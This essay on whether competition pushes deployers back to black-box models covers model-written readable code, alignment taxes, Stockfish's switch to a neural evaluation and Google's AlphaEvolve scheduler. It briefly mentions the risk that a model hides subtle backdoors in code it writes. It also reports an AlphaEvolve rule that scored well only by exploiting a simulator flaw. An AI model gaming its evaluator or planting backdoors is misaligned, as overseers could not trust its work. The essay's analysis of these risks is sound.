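# Whether competitive pressure would push deployment back to black-box models

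## The proposal to deploy readable systems, and the competitive objection

Most AI products today run on large neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted. These networks are called black-box models because an engineer can inspect all of those numbers and still not know what the network will do with the next input. A transparent artifact, such as a lender's points table for loan applications, is a program, rule list, formula or simple statistical model whose workings a competent person can read and check.

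Several AI safety researchers have proposed using black-box models to build transparent systems. A laboratory would keep its frontier models (the most capable general models) on its own premises. Hospitals, banks and factories would receive only the programs those models write. Using a model to build a system that then runs without it is called design-time use. People would check the programs, so they would not have to establish that the model itself is trustworthy.

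The main practical objection is that a firm or state that deploys only readable systems may lose to a competitor that deploys the powerful black-box model itself. If enough firms and states expect to lose this way, few will limit themselves to readable systems.

### A network that writes the program

In a short forum post, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, Skalse (2023) proposes asking an LLM to write a readable program and having people check the program. A reader can check a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician who found it, but to accept a chess move as good, one must trust the player or be good at chess. Much of what people want from AI is like the chess move, since automation saves little labour if a human has to verify every output. If the LLM instead writes a readable program that picks chess moves, and the program survives inspection,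 people can trust its moves whatever they think of the LLM.

Skalse gives the example of a developer who wants a medical advice system that will never recommend homeopathy. Further training and hostile test prompts can make the bad advice rare in a language model, but nobody can test every input. Skalse would instead have the model write an expert system, a collection of explicit rules, and use that to give the advice. An auditor might then be able to show that no input produces a recommendation of homeopathy. Skalse thought GPT-4, the leading model at the time, could already write a decent expert system "with a little bit of direction". Two years later, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had language models write knowledge bases in Prolog, a logic programming language, for human experts to validate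 and correct. They reported strong adherence to the facts in domains they had deliberately kept narrow.

The scheme still requires some trust in the network. Skalse concedes that developers must at least be able to get it to write code free of backdoors too subtle for them to find. He expects this to be much easier than making an autonomous agent safe, because writing software is a bounded task that needs no lasting goals.

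Segerie and Gédéon (2024), in *Constructability*, turned the same idea into a development process. The system starts as ordinary code. A language model proposes each new feature or correction as a pull request (a change that reviewers can accept or reject), and humans and other models review and test it before it goes in. Segerie and Gédéon doubted that code alone would be enough for now, so they also allowed hybrids, in which a readable structure connects small networks that each do one narrow job.

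Segerie and Gédéon base their case for feasibility partly on what human programmers have built unaided, such as the chess engine Stockfish, and partly on labour. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 100 person-years. They quote a forecast that the owner of a 2030 model could run enough copies of it to do 1.8 million years of work, and they estimate that Google's entire codebase took roughly 0.6 million. But labour only helps if there is a readable program to find. They say the crux is whether systems made of separable, explainable parts can match large networks at all, and they leave that question open.

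They tried a small case, telling one class of photographs, mostly daisies, from everything else. They divided the flower into a head, a leaf and a stem, and divided the head into petals and a central disk. Separate networks of 960 parameters each learned to recognise petals, disks, leaves and stems, at about 90% accuracy. A 25-parameter network combined petal and disk into a flower-head detector, which reached 85%, and another 25-parameter network made the final classification. The combined system was right 76% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network of about 1,000 parameters, trained as a whole, scored 92%.

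The readable version made three times as many errors as its rival, 24% against 8%. The rival was tiny, and a modern image classifier would presumably have widened the gap. The process was also less automatic than the plan requires. Segerie and Gédéon had hoped that a language model would sort the image fragments used for training, but they found it too unreliable and sorted them by hand. They were able to replace the petal network with another, trained separately on slightly different data, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. This mattered because the design was meant to let people swap and inspect parts. However, the experiment covered only one flower and used the models of early 2024, so it is weak evidence about what a frontier model could build now.

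### Does more intelligence make exporting easier?

In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark urged developers to stop assuming that they will deploy their strongest networks, and to have those networks export what they know as verified code instead. He argued that if a brilliant researcher found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, nobody would put the researcher in the cockpit; they would ask for the code and check it. He conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted this way grows with its intelligence. Cats cannot write down anything they know, people can write down a modest fraction, and a system near superintelligence might be able to write down a great deal.

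Tegmark also asks for more than readable code. In what he calls vericoding, a human writes a formal specification, and the AI writes both the program and a mathematical proof that the program meets it. The program and the proof may be too long for anyone to read, but a checker of about 300 lines can confirm that the proof is valid. Segerie and Gédéon ask only for legibility because, they argue, a proof is only as good as the model of reality behind it. This limitation hardly matters for an encryption routine, but for medical advice someone would first have to specify formally what good advice is.

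Tegmark gave vericoding success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. For an easier task, in which the program already exists and the AI only has to get it through the verifier, he reported a rise from 68% to 96% in a year. That comparison slightly overstates the improvement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis by a contributor to the same benchmark work, explains that 68% was the best single result in the original study, while 96% counts every problem that at least one of several models solved. The best single model reached about 89%. Success rates are lower on harder problems. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on classical textbook algorithms and found a success rate of only 7.8% in Lean, even with 15 rounds of repair, although newer models will probably do better.

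Even if Tegmark's conjecture is right, it does not settle the competitive question. In a hypothetical example, a model has 100 units of useful knowledge, 30% of it exportable, and its successor has 1,000 units, 60% of it exportable. The exportable share doubles, but the knowledge available only to developers who deploy the network grows almost sixfold, from 70 units to 400.

An older view suggests that the share might eventually fall. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) reported that Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, expected networks to become easier to understand as they improved, because stronger ones form cleaner concepts, but only up to about human level. Past that, he expected the concepts to turn alien. Hubinger thought this decline might disappear if AI systems helped people interpret the networks. Tegmark's view relies on such help, since the network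 does its own exporting, so it conflicts with Olah's less than it first seems to. Nobody has tested either view on a model far above human ability.

Olah listed four ways that understanding networks could make AI safer, and the one he ranked last is known as microscope AI. Developers would train a network on a large body of data but never let it act. They would study its insides to find out what it had learned about the world, then use that knowledge themselves. According to Hubinger, Olah agreed that microscope AI was unlikely to be competitive unless tools for reading networks were very good and the leading group of developers was far enough ahead to accept the disadvantage.

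### Two gaps

"Less competitive" can mean two things. The accuracy gap is how much worse the transparent artifact does on the same task, which was 16 percentage points in the flower experiment. The generality gap is the set of tasks that a frontier model can attempt but the artifact cannot. For example, the daisy detector cannot recognise a bus or explain its answer to a botanist.

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, had a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write Python programs to play 16 one-player text games. The model revised each program over up to 256 rounds based on how it played, and the finished programs ran without any language model. Their average reward was 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting, one of the strongest models available a few months earlier. However, GPT-5.2 did better on five games and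 the programs on three, with eight ties, so the results are best read as roughly equal. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 trials cost about $640.

There was little or no accuracy gap on these games, but a generality gap remained because each game needed its own program, while GPT-5.2 played all 16. Lou and colleagues did not attempt complete programs for two-player games, which require reasoning about an opponent, and they had excluded free-conversation games from the start. They also did not test whether a person could follow the programs, and a long Python file can be hard to understand.

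Rule lists are easier to read. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had an inexpensive language model write classification rules one at a time. For each rule, they showed it a sample weighted towards the cases that earlier rules had got wrong. The lists typically had about 5 to 14 rules. With 1,200 training examples, their error rate averaged 22.5% over seven datasets, against 23.4% for a classic rule-learning program given samples of the same size. The comparison was with other interpretable methods, so the results show that readable models are getting easier to build, but not how far they trail a black box.

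The generality gap looks most awkward in medicine, which is Skalse's own example. Rules can encode a treatment guideline, but a patient's history arrives as letters, scans and handwritten notes. In *Expertise Is What We Want*, Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025) describe a system that their company, Color Health, built to plan the tests that newly diagnosed cancer patients need. It uses expert-system rules for the clinical logic and a language model for the records, and the company reports better than 95% accuracy. A strict version of Skalse's proposal would exclude the language model, so somebody would have to type the records into a form.

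### The objection, and what its proponents concede

Segerie and Gédéon raise the competitive objection to their own plan. It requires laboratories to refrain from using their powerful models directly, which they call "very unstable", and they add that the world does not seem to be heading that way. They want a multinational agreement to keep such models inside laboratories, and argue that coordination of this kind would be necessary even if nobody pursued constructability. That may be true, but the plan still depends on an agreement that does not exist.

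The alignment tax is the general term for the performance, money or time that a developer gives up by choosing a safer system. *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, an essay, traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, with popularising the term. *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's reference pages, explains that nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system if there is no tax, and that the safe system is useless if the tax is maximal. Christiano thought that a tax between these extremes could be handled by finding actors willing to bear it or by doing research to lower it.

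Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay written within weeks of ChatGPT's release. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the extra effort and expense of building the safer model. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay in deploying it. Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by the extra computing needed at run time to recover the lost ability. If a model must answer everything twice to match the unaligned model, its performance tax is 100%.

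That measure fits transparent artifacts poorly. When a program matches the model and takes almost no compute to run, as in the text games, the tax is negative. When the program cannot attempt the task, no amount of extra compute helps, so the tax has no finite value. Both can be true of the same artifact, depending on what the customer wants done.

Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, especially for models that customers use over the internet, because they can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He noted that the products also differed in other ways, so the stricter limits may not have caused the lower adoption. He also gave a counterexample, OpenAI's aligned InstructGPT models, which customers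 mostly preferred to the raw models of similar size because the raw ones were hard to steer.

Delay can matter more than price or quality. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates performance, cost and date, and notes that which one decides the winner varies by contest. In a scenario where one AI system improves itself explosively, a project that is twice as capable and half the price but 100 days late loses. In a slow economic contest, the date hardly matters. Transparent artifacts should do best in contests over cost. They will be somewhat late, because the frontier model must exist before it can write them and auditors then need time to audit them.

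Skalse replied to the objection under his post that some loss of performance is acceptable in exchange for transparency, as long as it is not too large. He also argued that the labour of making hand-written systems, rather than poor performance, had held them back, and that a fleet of AI programmers could do 1,000 years of work in a weekend.

A commenter under Skalse's post asked for an interesting, hard task on which an expert system would beat a billion-parameter network trained on examples from GPT-4. He guessed that there was none, because hard tasks are full of edge cases that break hand-written rules. Skalse had no example to offer. The challenge matters because such a network is a black box but is also cheap, so a readable system may not be able to undercut it as it can the enormous, expensive frontier model that people usually picture as its competitor.

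### The deployer's choice as a sum

None of these authors writes the choice out as a formula. The inequality here is this text's own bookkeeping, a way of keeping the considerations apart. A deployer who cares about its own balance sheet picks the transparent artifact when

ΔV ≤ ΔC + T + ΔL

ΔV is the value the deployer loses through the accuracy and generality gaps. ΔC is the running cost it saves by not using the large model, minus the one-off cost of writing and auditing the artifact, spread over the artifact's years of service. T is the trust premium, the extra that buyers will pay for a system they can read. ΔL is the reduction in the deployer's own losses, such as those from lawsuits, fines and repairs after failures.

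Suppose a company sells a symptom-checking service and is choosing between a black-box network and a readable version. The readable version would lose the company $10 million a year in value, but it would save $3 million in running costs, earn a $2 million premium and avoid $2 million in losses (ΔL). These benefits total only $7 million, so the company deploys the network. If a court ruling then made the company liable for more of its mistakes, raising ΔL to $6 million, the benefits would total $11 million and the company would choose the readable version, even though the technology had not changed.

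The commenter's small network can reverse this outcome. If the alternative is a cheap distilled model that performs as well as the large one, the saving on running costs might be 0.5 instead of 3. The sum then falls to 8.5, so the company goes back to a black box.

The inequality leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the readable version would also prevent 13 in expected harm to people outside the company and its customers. Counting everyone, the original case for it was 20 against 10, but the company counted only 7 against 10 and chose the network. Liability law makes the company bear some of that 13, and the ruling in the example made it bear 4. This approach is limited for the disasters that most worry safety researchers, because a company cannot pay for damage beyond what it owns.

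Competition can raise ΔV. The figure of 10 was based on customers who have no better alternative and so only use a weaker service somewhat less. If a competitor offers the network at the same price, some of them will leave, and ΔV might rise to 25. The company could cut its price to keep them, but that would also lose it money, and in a crowded market it may have little margin left to cut. If the premium and the running costs stay the same, avoided losses would have to reach 20, rather than 5, to justify the artifact.

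One firm's choice therefore depends on what the others do, as in formal models of technology races. A firm defects if it deploys the more capable black-box model while others hold back, or after agreeing not to. With ΔL at 6, the company in the example prefers the readable system, by 11 to 10, as long as its competitors also use readable systems. If a single competitor defects, the comparison becomes 11 to 25 in favor of the black-box model.

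## Chess engines: readable rules replaced by a network

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers develop. For its first twelve years it judged positions with a formula that people could read, and in 2020 its developers began replacing the formula with a neural network. They tested the change over tens of thousands of games, so the accuracy gap between the formula and the network is known more precisely here than in almost any other field.

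### How the handcrafted engine worked

A chess engine has two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search tries a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, until it reaches a certain depth. The evaluation function scores each position at the end of these lines, with a positive number if White is better and a negative one if Black is. The search then works backwards to the first move, assuming both sides choose their best moves. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which saves time by dropping a move as soon as one reply makes it worse than an alternative already examined.

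*Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish's evaluation was hard-coded from chess concepts until version 11. A University of Vermont page reproduces the part for the middle game, which adds up terms for piece values, pawns, mobility, threats, space, king safety and a few other things. Most terms are White's score minus Black's. If White is a pawn ahead (+1.0) and has more mobile pieces (+0.2) but an exposed king (−0.5), the total is 0.7 in White's favour, and a player who disagrees can see which term is responsible. Experts chose the concepts, while the weights came largely from Fishtest, the project's shared testing network, where volunteers' computers play a changed version against the old one.

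This formula was enough for superhuman play. When the Stockfish team announced version 11, the last release to rely on it alone, they estimated that the program could hold its own against the human world champion even if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time. In October 2019, Stockfish had also beaten an engine derived from Leela, a neural-network chess program, in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Segerie and Gédéon cite this older Stockfish in support of constructability, their plan for building AI as reviewable code. They note that it gained more than 700 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating scale for chess, while its code stayed about the same length. That is good evidence that a readable system can become superhuman without growing beyond what people can maintain, but it doesn't show whether such a system can stay ahead of its competitors.

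### The switch

The replacement was a small network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", which Yu Nasu designed in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It takes the positions of the pieces relative to the kings and outputs a single score. A move changes only a few of the inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of test results, turning this shortcut off in a 2023 version reduced the engine's speed by 46% and its strength by about 68 Elo.

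The first networks learned to predict the score that the old evaluation formula, which they were to replace, produced after a search of moderate depth. A network could therefore estimate, roughly and without searching, what the formula found only by looking several moves ahead. It ran at about half the speed, but its more accurate evaluations more than made up for that.

The developers merged NNUE into Stockfish on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a match of 60,000 fast games between the two evaluations, in which the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored 63.0%. The Elo formula links an expected score E to a rating difference D:

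E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A score of 63.0% corresponds to a difference of 92.8 Elo. In a second match, with more computing power and longer games, the difference was 89.5 Elo. Most games in that match were draws, and the network lost only 7%.

At first users had to switch the network on. Later that month it became the default as part of a hybrid. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the network evaluated positions where material was fairly even, and the faster handcrafted formula evaluated the rest. The hybrid gained another 20 Elo, so for a while the readable formula still helped the engine play better.

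Stockfish 12 came out in September 2020. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers, 2020) reported a gain of 130 Elo over version 11. In a later tournament between old releases, recorded in *Useful data*, the gain was 174 to 217 Elo, depending on the opening positions, compared with only 24 to 32 from version 10 to version 11. Stockfish 12 also included changes other than the network, so the matches of August 2020 better measure how much the network itself added.

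The old formula stayed in the program for three more years. *Classical Stockfish*, a forum discussion (DrCliche, 2020), mentions that some volunteers still worked on it in the first months, but the project later described it as frozen. The networks kept improving. *SF wiki exploration*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, quotes an estimate from Stockfish's documentation that the old formula was about 250 Elo weaker. Part of that gap probably came from the search, which the developers were now tuning to suit the network.

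Leike's performance tax, the extra computing needed to recover lost ability, helps show how large these gaps are. In an older test in *Useful data*, eight times the thinking time added 218 Elo, or about 73 per doubling. At that rate, the handcrafted engine would have needed about two and a half times the computing to match the network in August 2020, and about eleven times to make up 250 Elo. The tax would have risen from roughly 150% to roughly 1,000%. These figures are crude because the gain from extra time varies with the version and the length of the game.

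In July 2023 Stockfish's maintainers deleted the formula, which made up roughly 25% of the code. The accompanying note, *Remove classical evaluation*, calls it "probably the best of its class" but unimportant for the engine's strength. The developers had hoped that it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it had not. The engine still used it only to score positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, where speed mattered more than precision. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the engine was about 2 Elo weaker without it. The maintainers accepted that loss so that they no longer had to maintain the formula.

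| Comparison | Elo difference | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Network against handcrafted evaluation, August 2020 | 93 | 63% |
| Stockfish 12 against 11, according to Doggers | 130 | 68% |
| Stockfish 12 against 11, later tournament | 174 to 217 | 73% to 78% |
| Network against handcrafted evaluation, later estimate | 250 | 81% |
| Stockfish with the old formula against Stockfish without it, July 2023 | 2 | 50.3% |

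Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without the handcrafted formula. It added a second, smaller network to evaluate easily decided positions, the only ones the formula had still handled. By 2026, Stockfish 19 had gone back to a single network, trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network, so the formula no longer supplied the training scores either. *PAWN* (2026), a paper on chess networks, gives a rating of 3692 for Stockfish 18 and an estimate of 2747 for the original version. Under the Elo system, the original would be expected to score less than half a point in 100 games against Stockfish 18.

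The search is still ordinary code that people write and review. DrCliche thought in 2020 that most of Stockfish's improvements were to the search, and it has improved a lot. Stockfish 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49. Networks that play without any search are much weaker. The best one described in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) reached grandmaster level, far below Stockfish. So a valuable half of the strongest chess engine remains readable. But a player who wants to know why Stockfish prefers one line to another can learn from the search only how the end of each line scored, and those scores come from the network.

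### What the players lost

Some users objected to the deletion. Soszynski (2023) opened the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* by asking what the option to turn off the network now did, and learned that the option was gone. A programmer who posts as amchess called the removal "a very bad idea". He argued that the old formula had about a dozen factors that matched those in strategy books. A program could switch some off to imitate a weaker human player, and a student could compare the formula's evaluation with the network's to see where the engine departed from familiar principles. He added that many grandmasters he knew found this comparison useful.

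Another participant, syzygy (2023), replied that there was room for more customisable engines, but wrote, "It is just not the goal of Stockfish to be that engine." Anyone who wanted the old formula could run an old version, and the standard program had never let users adjust the individual terms anyway. syzygy wrote that the formula's developers might be sad to see it go, but that it was hard to justify using Fishtest's computing time on code that did not make the engine stronger. amchess was already keeping the formula in ShashChess, his own modified version of Stockfish.

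The engine's output also became harder to interpret. A score of 1.0 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. The network's scores depend much less on material, so Stockfish's developers redefined 1.0 as a 50% chance of winning.

Researchers still use the old formula too. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) took its concepts from Stockfish 8 to find out which human ideas DeepMind's chess network had learned. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of Leela, used the same version and explains that no newer interpretable evaluation exists. Playing strength does not matter for this work, because the researchers only need a list of chess ideas that a computer can measure. They wanted a readable evaluation, but they had no say in Stockfish's purpose, and the old version already met most of their need.

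### A contest with nothing to offset strength

In the inequality for a deployer's choice, almost every term on the readable side is zero for a chess engine. Bad moves don't lead to lawsuits, so there are no losses to avoid (ΔL), and the program is free, so there is no premium to earn (T). The network ran on the same processors as the formula, so keeping the formula saved little or nothing on hardware, and it added maintenance work. The only remaining term was lost playing strength (ΔV), which Fishtest could measure to within a couple of Elo points. Under these conditions, the developers made the network the default in less than a month.

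Stockfish's developers adopted NNUE when their engine was already ahead. *PAWN* credits NNUE with returning Stockfish to the top after AlphaZero had beaten it, but the handcrafted version had already regained the TCEC title in 2019. *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*, an account of the season that began on the day of the merge, calls Stockfish the competition's most successful champion. Their switch counts against the hope that a lead would let a developer keep its system readable, although Stockfish's team had no safety reason to try.

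The winning network was also tiny compared with today's language models. It was the kind of cheap, specialised rival that the commenter under Skalse's post had in mind, and the formula could not beat it on cost.

Chess also exaggerates the pressure because engines compete for rank. A small difference in strength can decide a title even when both programs play far better than any human. Ben Krik, another participant in the 2023 thread, estimated that Stockfish 16 with the network removed was still among the top 14 or 15 engines. Either version would have served a customer well if they only needed superhuman chess. Where a product only has to be good enough, a similar gap might hurt the seller much less.

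### Could a readable evaluation catch up?

The people who wrote the handcrafted formula found it hard to put what they knew into numbers. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the example of a strong player who rejects a move by saying "Nah you just don't play like that", which nobody knows how to turn into a formula. Language models can now try many more ideas than a group of volunteers could.

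Poesia and Sampaio had GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, write up to 1,000 Python functions that each measured one feature of a position, such as how close the pawns were to promotion. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, combined the features into an estimate of White's chance of winning. The system then chose the move that led to the position it rated best, without looking further ahead. After training on 200,000 positions, it picked Stockfish's preferred move 33.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for random choice and 30.3% for a neural network trained on 50 million positions.

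With 500 million positions, though, the same kind of network reached 58.5%. The readable forest did well with little data but gained almost nothing from more than 200,000 positions. A stronger model might write better features, but that alone would not make the forest keep improving with more data.

There may also be a limit to how fully anyone can explain very strong play. Suppose an odd arrangement of pieces wins slightly more often than expected, and the only reason anyone can give is that it has done so over millions of games. An engine near 3,600 Elo may depend on thousands of facts like this. If so, every explanation of its play eventually ends at "it works on average", and no full explanation exists.

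The handcrafted formula had the same problem in a milder form. Its concepts came from human chess knowledge, but many of its weights were chosen because they won the most test games. People still reasonably called it readable, because they could see what each rule did even when they could not say why its weight was best. That is often enough for an audit. For example, an auditor can confirm that a medical program never recommends homeopathy by checking what its rules can output, without knowing why they predict recovery so well. Size is a harder problem. One of Poesia and Sampaio's chess models can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code, with 500 decision trees on top. A programmer could follow any single function in it, but would struggle to predict their combined result in a new position.

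## Google's data-centre scheduler: a generated formula preferred to a network

Stockfish's developers gave up a readable formula because a network played better. When Google wanted a better rule for assigning jobs to the computers in its data centres, it instead chose a short formula that language models had written. Google says the formula also performed better than the neural-network approach it had considered. This is probably the clearest case so far of large models writing something transparent that was chosen over a neural network.

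### How AlphaEvolve writes a program

The formula came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated trial and selection. An engineer supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The engineer also writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.

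AlphaEvolve then takes a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with some other successful programs and their scores. A language model proposes an edit. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program, and AlphaEvolve stores the result. High-scoring programs are more likely to be the starting point for later edits, so the best score tends to rise over thousands of attempts. The database also keeps programs that work in different ways, which stops the search from settling too early on one idea.

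The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one that produced many proposals and a stronger one that occasionally produced better ones. Bad suggestions from either model did little harm because the resulting programs scored badly. AlphaEvolve depends on these scores, so it only works on problems for which somebody can write an evaluator. Novikov and colleagues accept that this rules out tasks that need manual experiments. The chosen program runs without any language model once the search ends, so the language models are used only at design time.

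### A score for each machine

Borg, the software that manages Google's computers, has to place each incoming job on a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. Sometimes a machine runs out of memory while many of its processor cores are idle, or the other way round. The leftover capacity is stranded, meaning no further job can use it.

The formula gives each suitable machine a score:

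score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's processor demand as a share of the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the job's memory demand as a share of the machine's free memory. Other objectives aside, Borg picks the machine whose score is highest, which means closest to zero.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5. Machine B has 10 cores and 10 gigabytes free, so c is 0.2 and m is 0.8.

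Machine A: −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3

Machine B: −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25

Borg would choose machine A, which would then have 2 cores and 8 gigabytes left, enough for another job of the same kind. Placing the job on machine B would leave 8 cores but only 2 gigabytes, so most of those cores might go unused.

The two ratios made the difference, since c and m add up to 1 on both machines. Their sum is smallest when c equals m, meaning the job needs processor and memory in the same proportion as the machine has them free. The rest of the formula, c + m, gives a higher score to machines with more room. A machine scores −2.2 if the job would take a tenth of both its free resources, and −3.8 if it would take nine tenths. Many textbook packing rules do the opposite and fill the fullest container first, so an engineer might ask why this preference suits Google's workloads. An engineer would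 also notice that a job requesting no memory would make the program divide by zero, and could check whether Borg allows such a request.

### Why Google chose the formula

AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg was already using. Google's engineers evaluated candidate formulas with a simulator of its data centres, based on historical snapshots of jobs and machines. They then tested the winning formula on recent workloads not used in the search, and it beat the existing rule. Google rolled it out to its entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements there agreed with the simulator, and that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the formula had already been in use for more than a year.

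The alternative was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. According to Novikov and colleagues, Google preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, which they call "essential qualities for a mission-critical system". If jobs start piling up on the wrong machines, an engineer can trace the problem through the formula's four terms.

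Google therefore gave up no performance to get a readable system. In the inequality for a deployer's choice, ΔV was zero or negative, so Google would have chosen the formula even if nobody had valued readability. We can't tell from this case how much performance Google would have given up for readability. But the case does show that a company can want readable code for ordinary operational reasons, without pressure from customers or regulators.

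All of these figures are Google's own, and outsiders can't test the formula on Google's fleet. Novikov and colleagues give no scores for the reinforcement learning approach and don't say how much work went into it. A network developed with more effort might have done better.

### A comparison with published scores

Google's work on compilers provides a comparison with figures for both sides. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. One of its decisions is whether to inline a function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function. Copying usually makes the program longer, but it can make other code unnecessary, so good choices shrink the program. Google was using a small neural network to make these choices for software that had to be compact.

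Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, used AlphaEvolve to write a replacement in ordinary code. Across more than ten of Google's programs, the new rule reduced size by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the network, and it did better than the network on most of them. It had 143 lines, while the standard hand-written rule had 2,115. Chen and colleagues could also explain why it worked. For example, it readily inlines functions that the program uses only once, because the original can then be deleted.

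The difference between 8.79% and 8.52% is too small to show that code is better than a network for this task. The network was about two years old, and its training had relied on the sizes of separately compiled pieces, whereas AlphaEvolve's evaluator measured the finished program. A newer network trained on the finished program's size might have done better. Still, the readable rule at least matched the system Google was using. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear what makes this method competitive with networks, or when engineers should prefer it. They also warn that a rule might need to be longer if it had to make programs both small and fast.

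### What made these results possible

The scheduling problem suited AlphaEvolve unusually well. Google could express its aim as a number, and the simulator could estimate that number without disturbing real jobs. The formula needed only four inputs: the CPU and memory a job required, and the CPU and memory a machine had free. A chess evaluation has to consider the position of every piece, so a network has many more patterns to find.

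Borg also excluded every machine that could not run the job before the formula ranked the rest. A bad formula could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it. The compiler similarly checked whether each copy was legal before consulting the rule, so a poor choice could make a program larger but not incorrect.

The results were weaker when the goal was harder to measure. Chen and colleagues also tried to write an inlining rule that made programs faster. Unlike size, speed varies between runs and takes longer to measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a rule that never inlined anything, and after 60 rounds its best rule still produced programs 2.4% slower than those produced with the standard rule. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat the standard rule from that starting point after about a week. It succeeded only when the researchers gave it the older model's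 best rule to improve, and the gain was 0.61%.

A simulator can also reward a flawed design. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design rules for a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that has to discard old data to make room for new data. One early rule seemed to beat the best existing design by 3% to 4%. It did this by skipping some writes, an action the simulator did not support. The skipped data vanished, so the simulated processor had less work to do. The researchers had compiled the simulator for speed, which removed its only check for skipped writes. A similar flaw in Google's data-centre simulator could have produced a formula that failed on real machines, so the measurements from the fleet are important evidence.

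Gupta and colleagues later found a rule that improved processor performance by 5.3% over the previous best design on records of Google's own workloads. The search took two days, although the result again came from a simulator. The models sometimes did not follow instructions and wrote complicated programs, so the researchers lowered the scores of long programs and discarded those above a size limit. This made the rules much easier to explain, but to understand one winning rule, the researchers still had to turn its mechanisms on one at a time and measure what each contributed.

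Some decisions related to scheduling may need more than a few inputs. A scheduler can pack virtual machines, the rented computers that share one physical server, more tightly if it knows how long each will run. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes using learned models to predict these run times. A data centre can therefore make one decision with a readable formula and another with a statistical model that may be much harder to read.

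### Beyond Google's data centres

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026. In the December announcement, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) recommended it for problems that customers could define in code and measure objectively. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that customers must still supply a starting program and an evaluator.

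These requirements are easiest to meet when a company wants shorter routes, faster code or more accurate forecasts. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that every published case had a number to optimise. AlphaEvolve has no such number when a program's quality depends on human judgement, which rules out part of what businesses want from language models. Designing the evaluator also takes work, because the search will exploit any property the evaluator doesn't measure. InfoQ adds that all the performance figures come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks.

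The method does not depend on Google. ADRS (2025), a Berkeley project, used an open-source version called OpenEvolve to improve a rule for renting cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at any time.

Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, describes the output as "human-readable, optimized code". But when that code sets out the design or training of a neural network, the network is still a black box. Google DeepMind's review *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) reports both readable systems and improvements to black-box models. The table below lists some of these results alongside the earlier work on Gemini. In it, rules and programs in ordinary code count as readable, although some may be long.

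| Use | Reported result | What the user runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganising stored data in Spanner, Google's database | 20% less write amplification (extra data written per request) | Rule in ordinary code |
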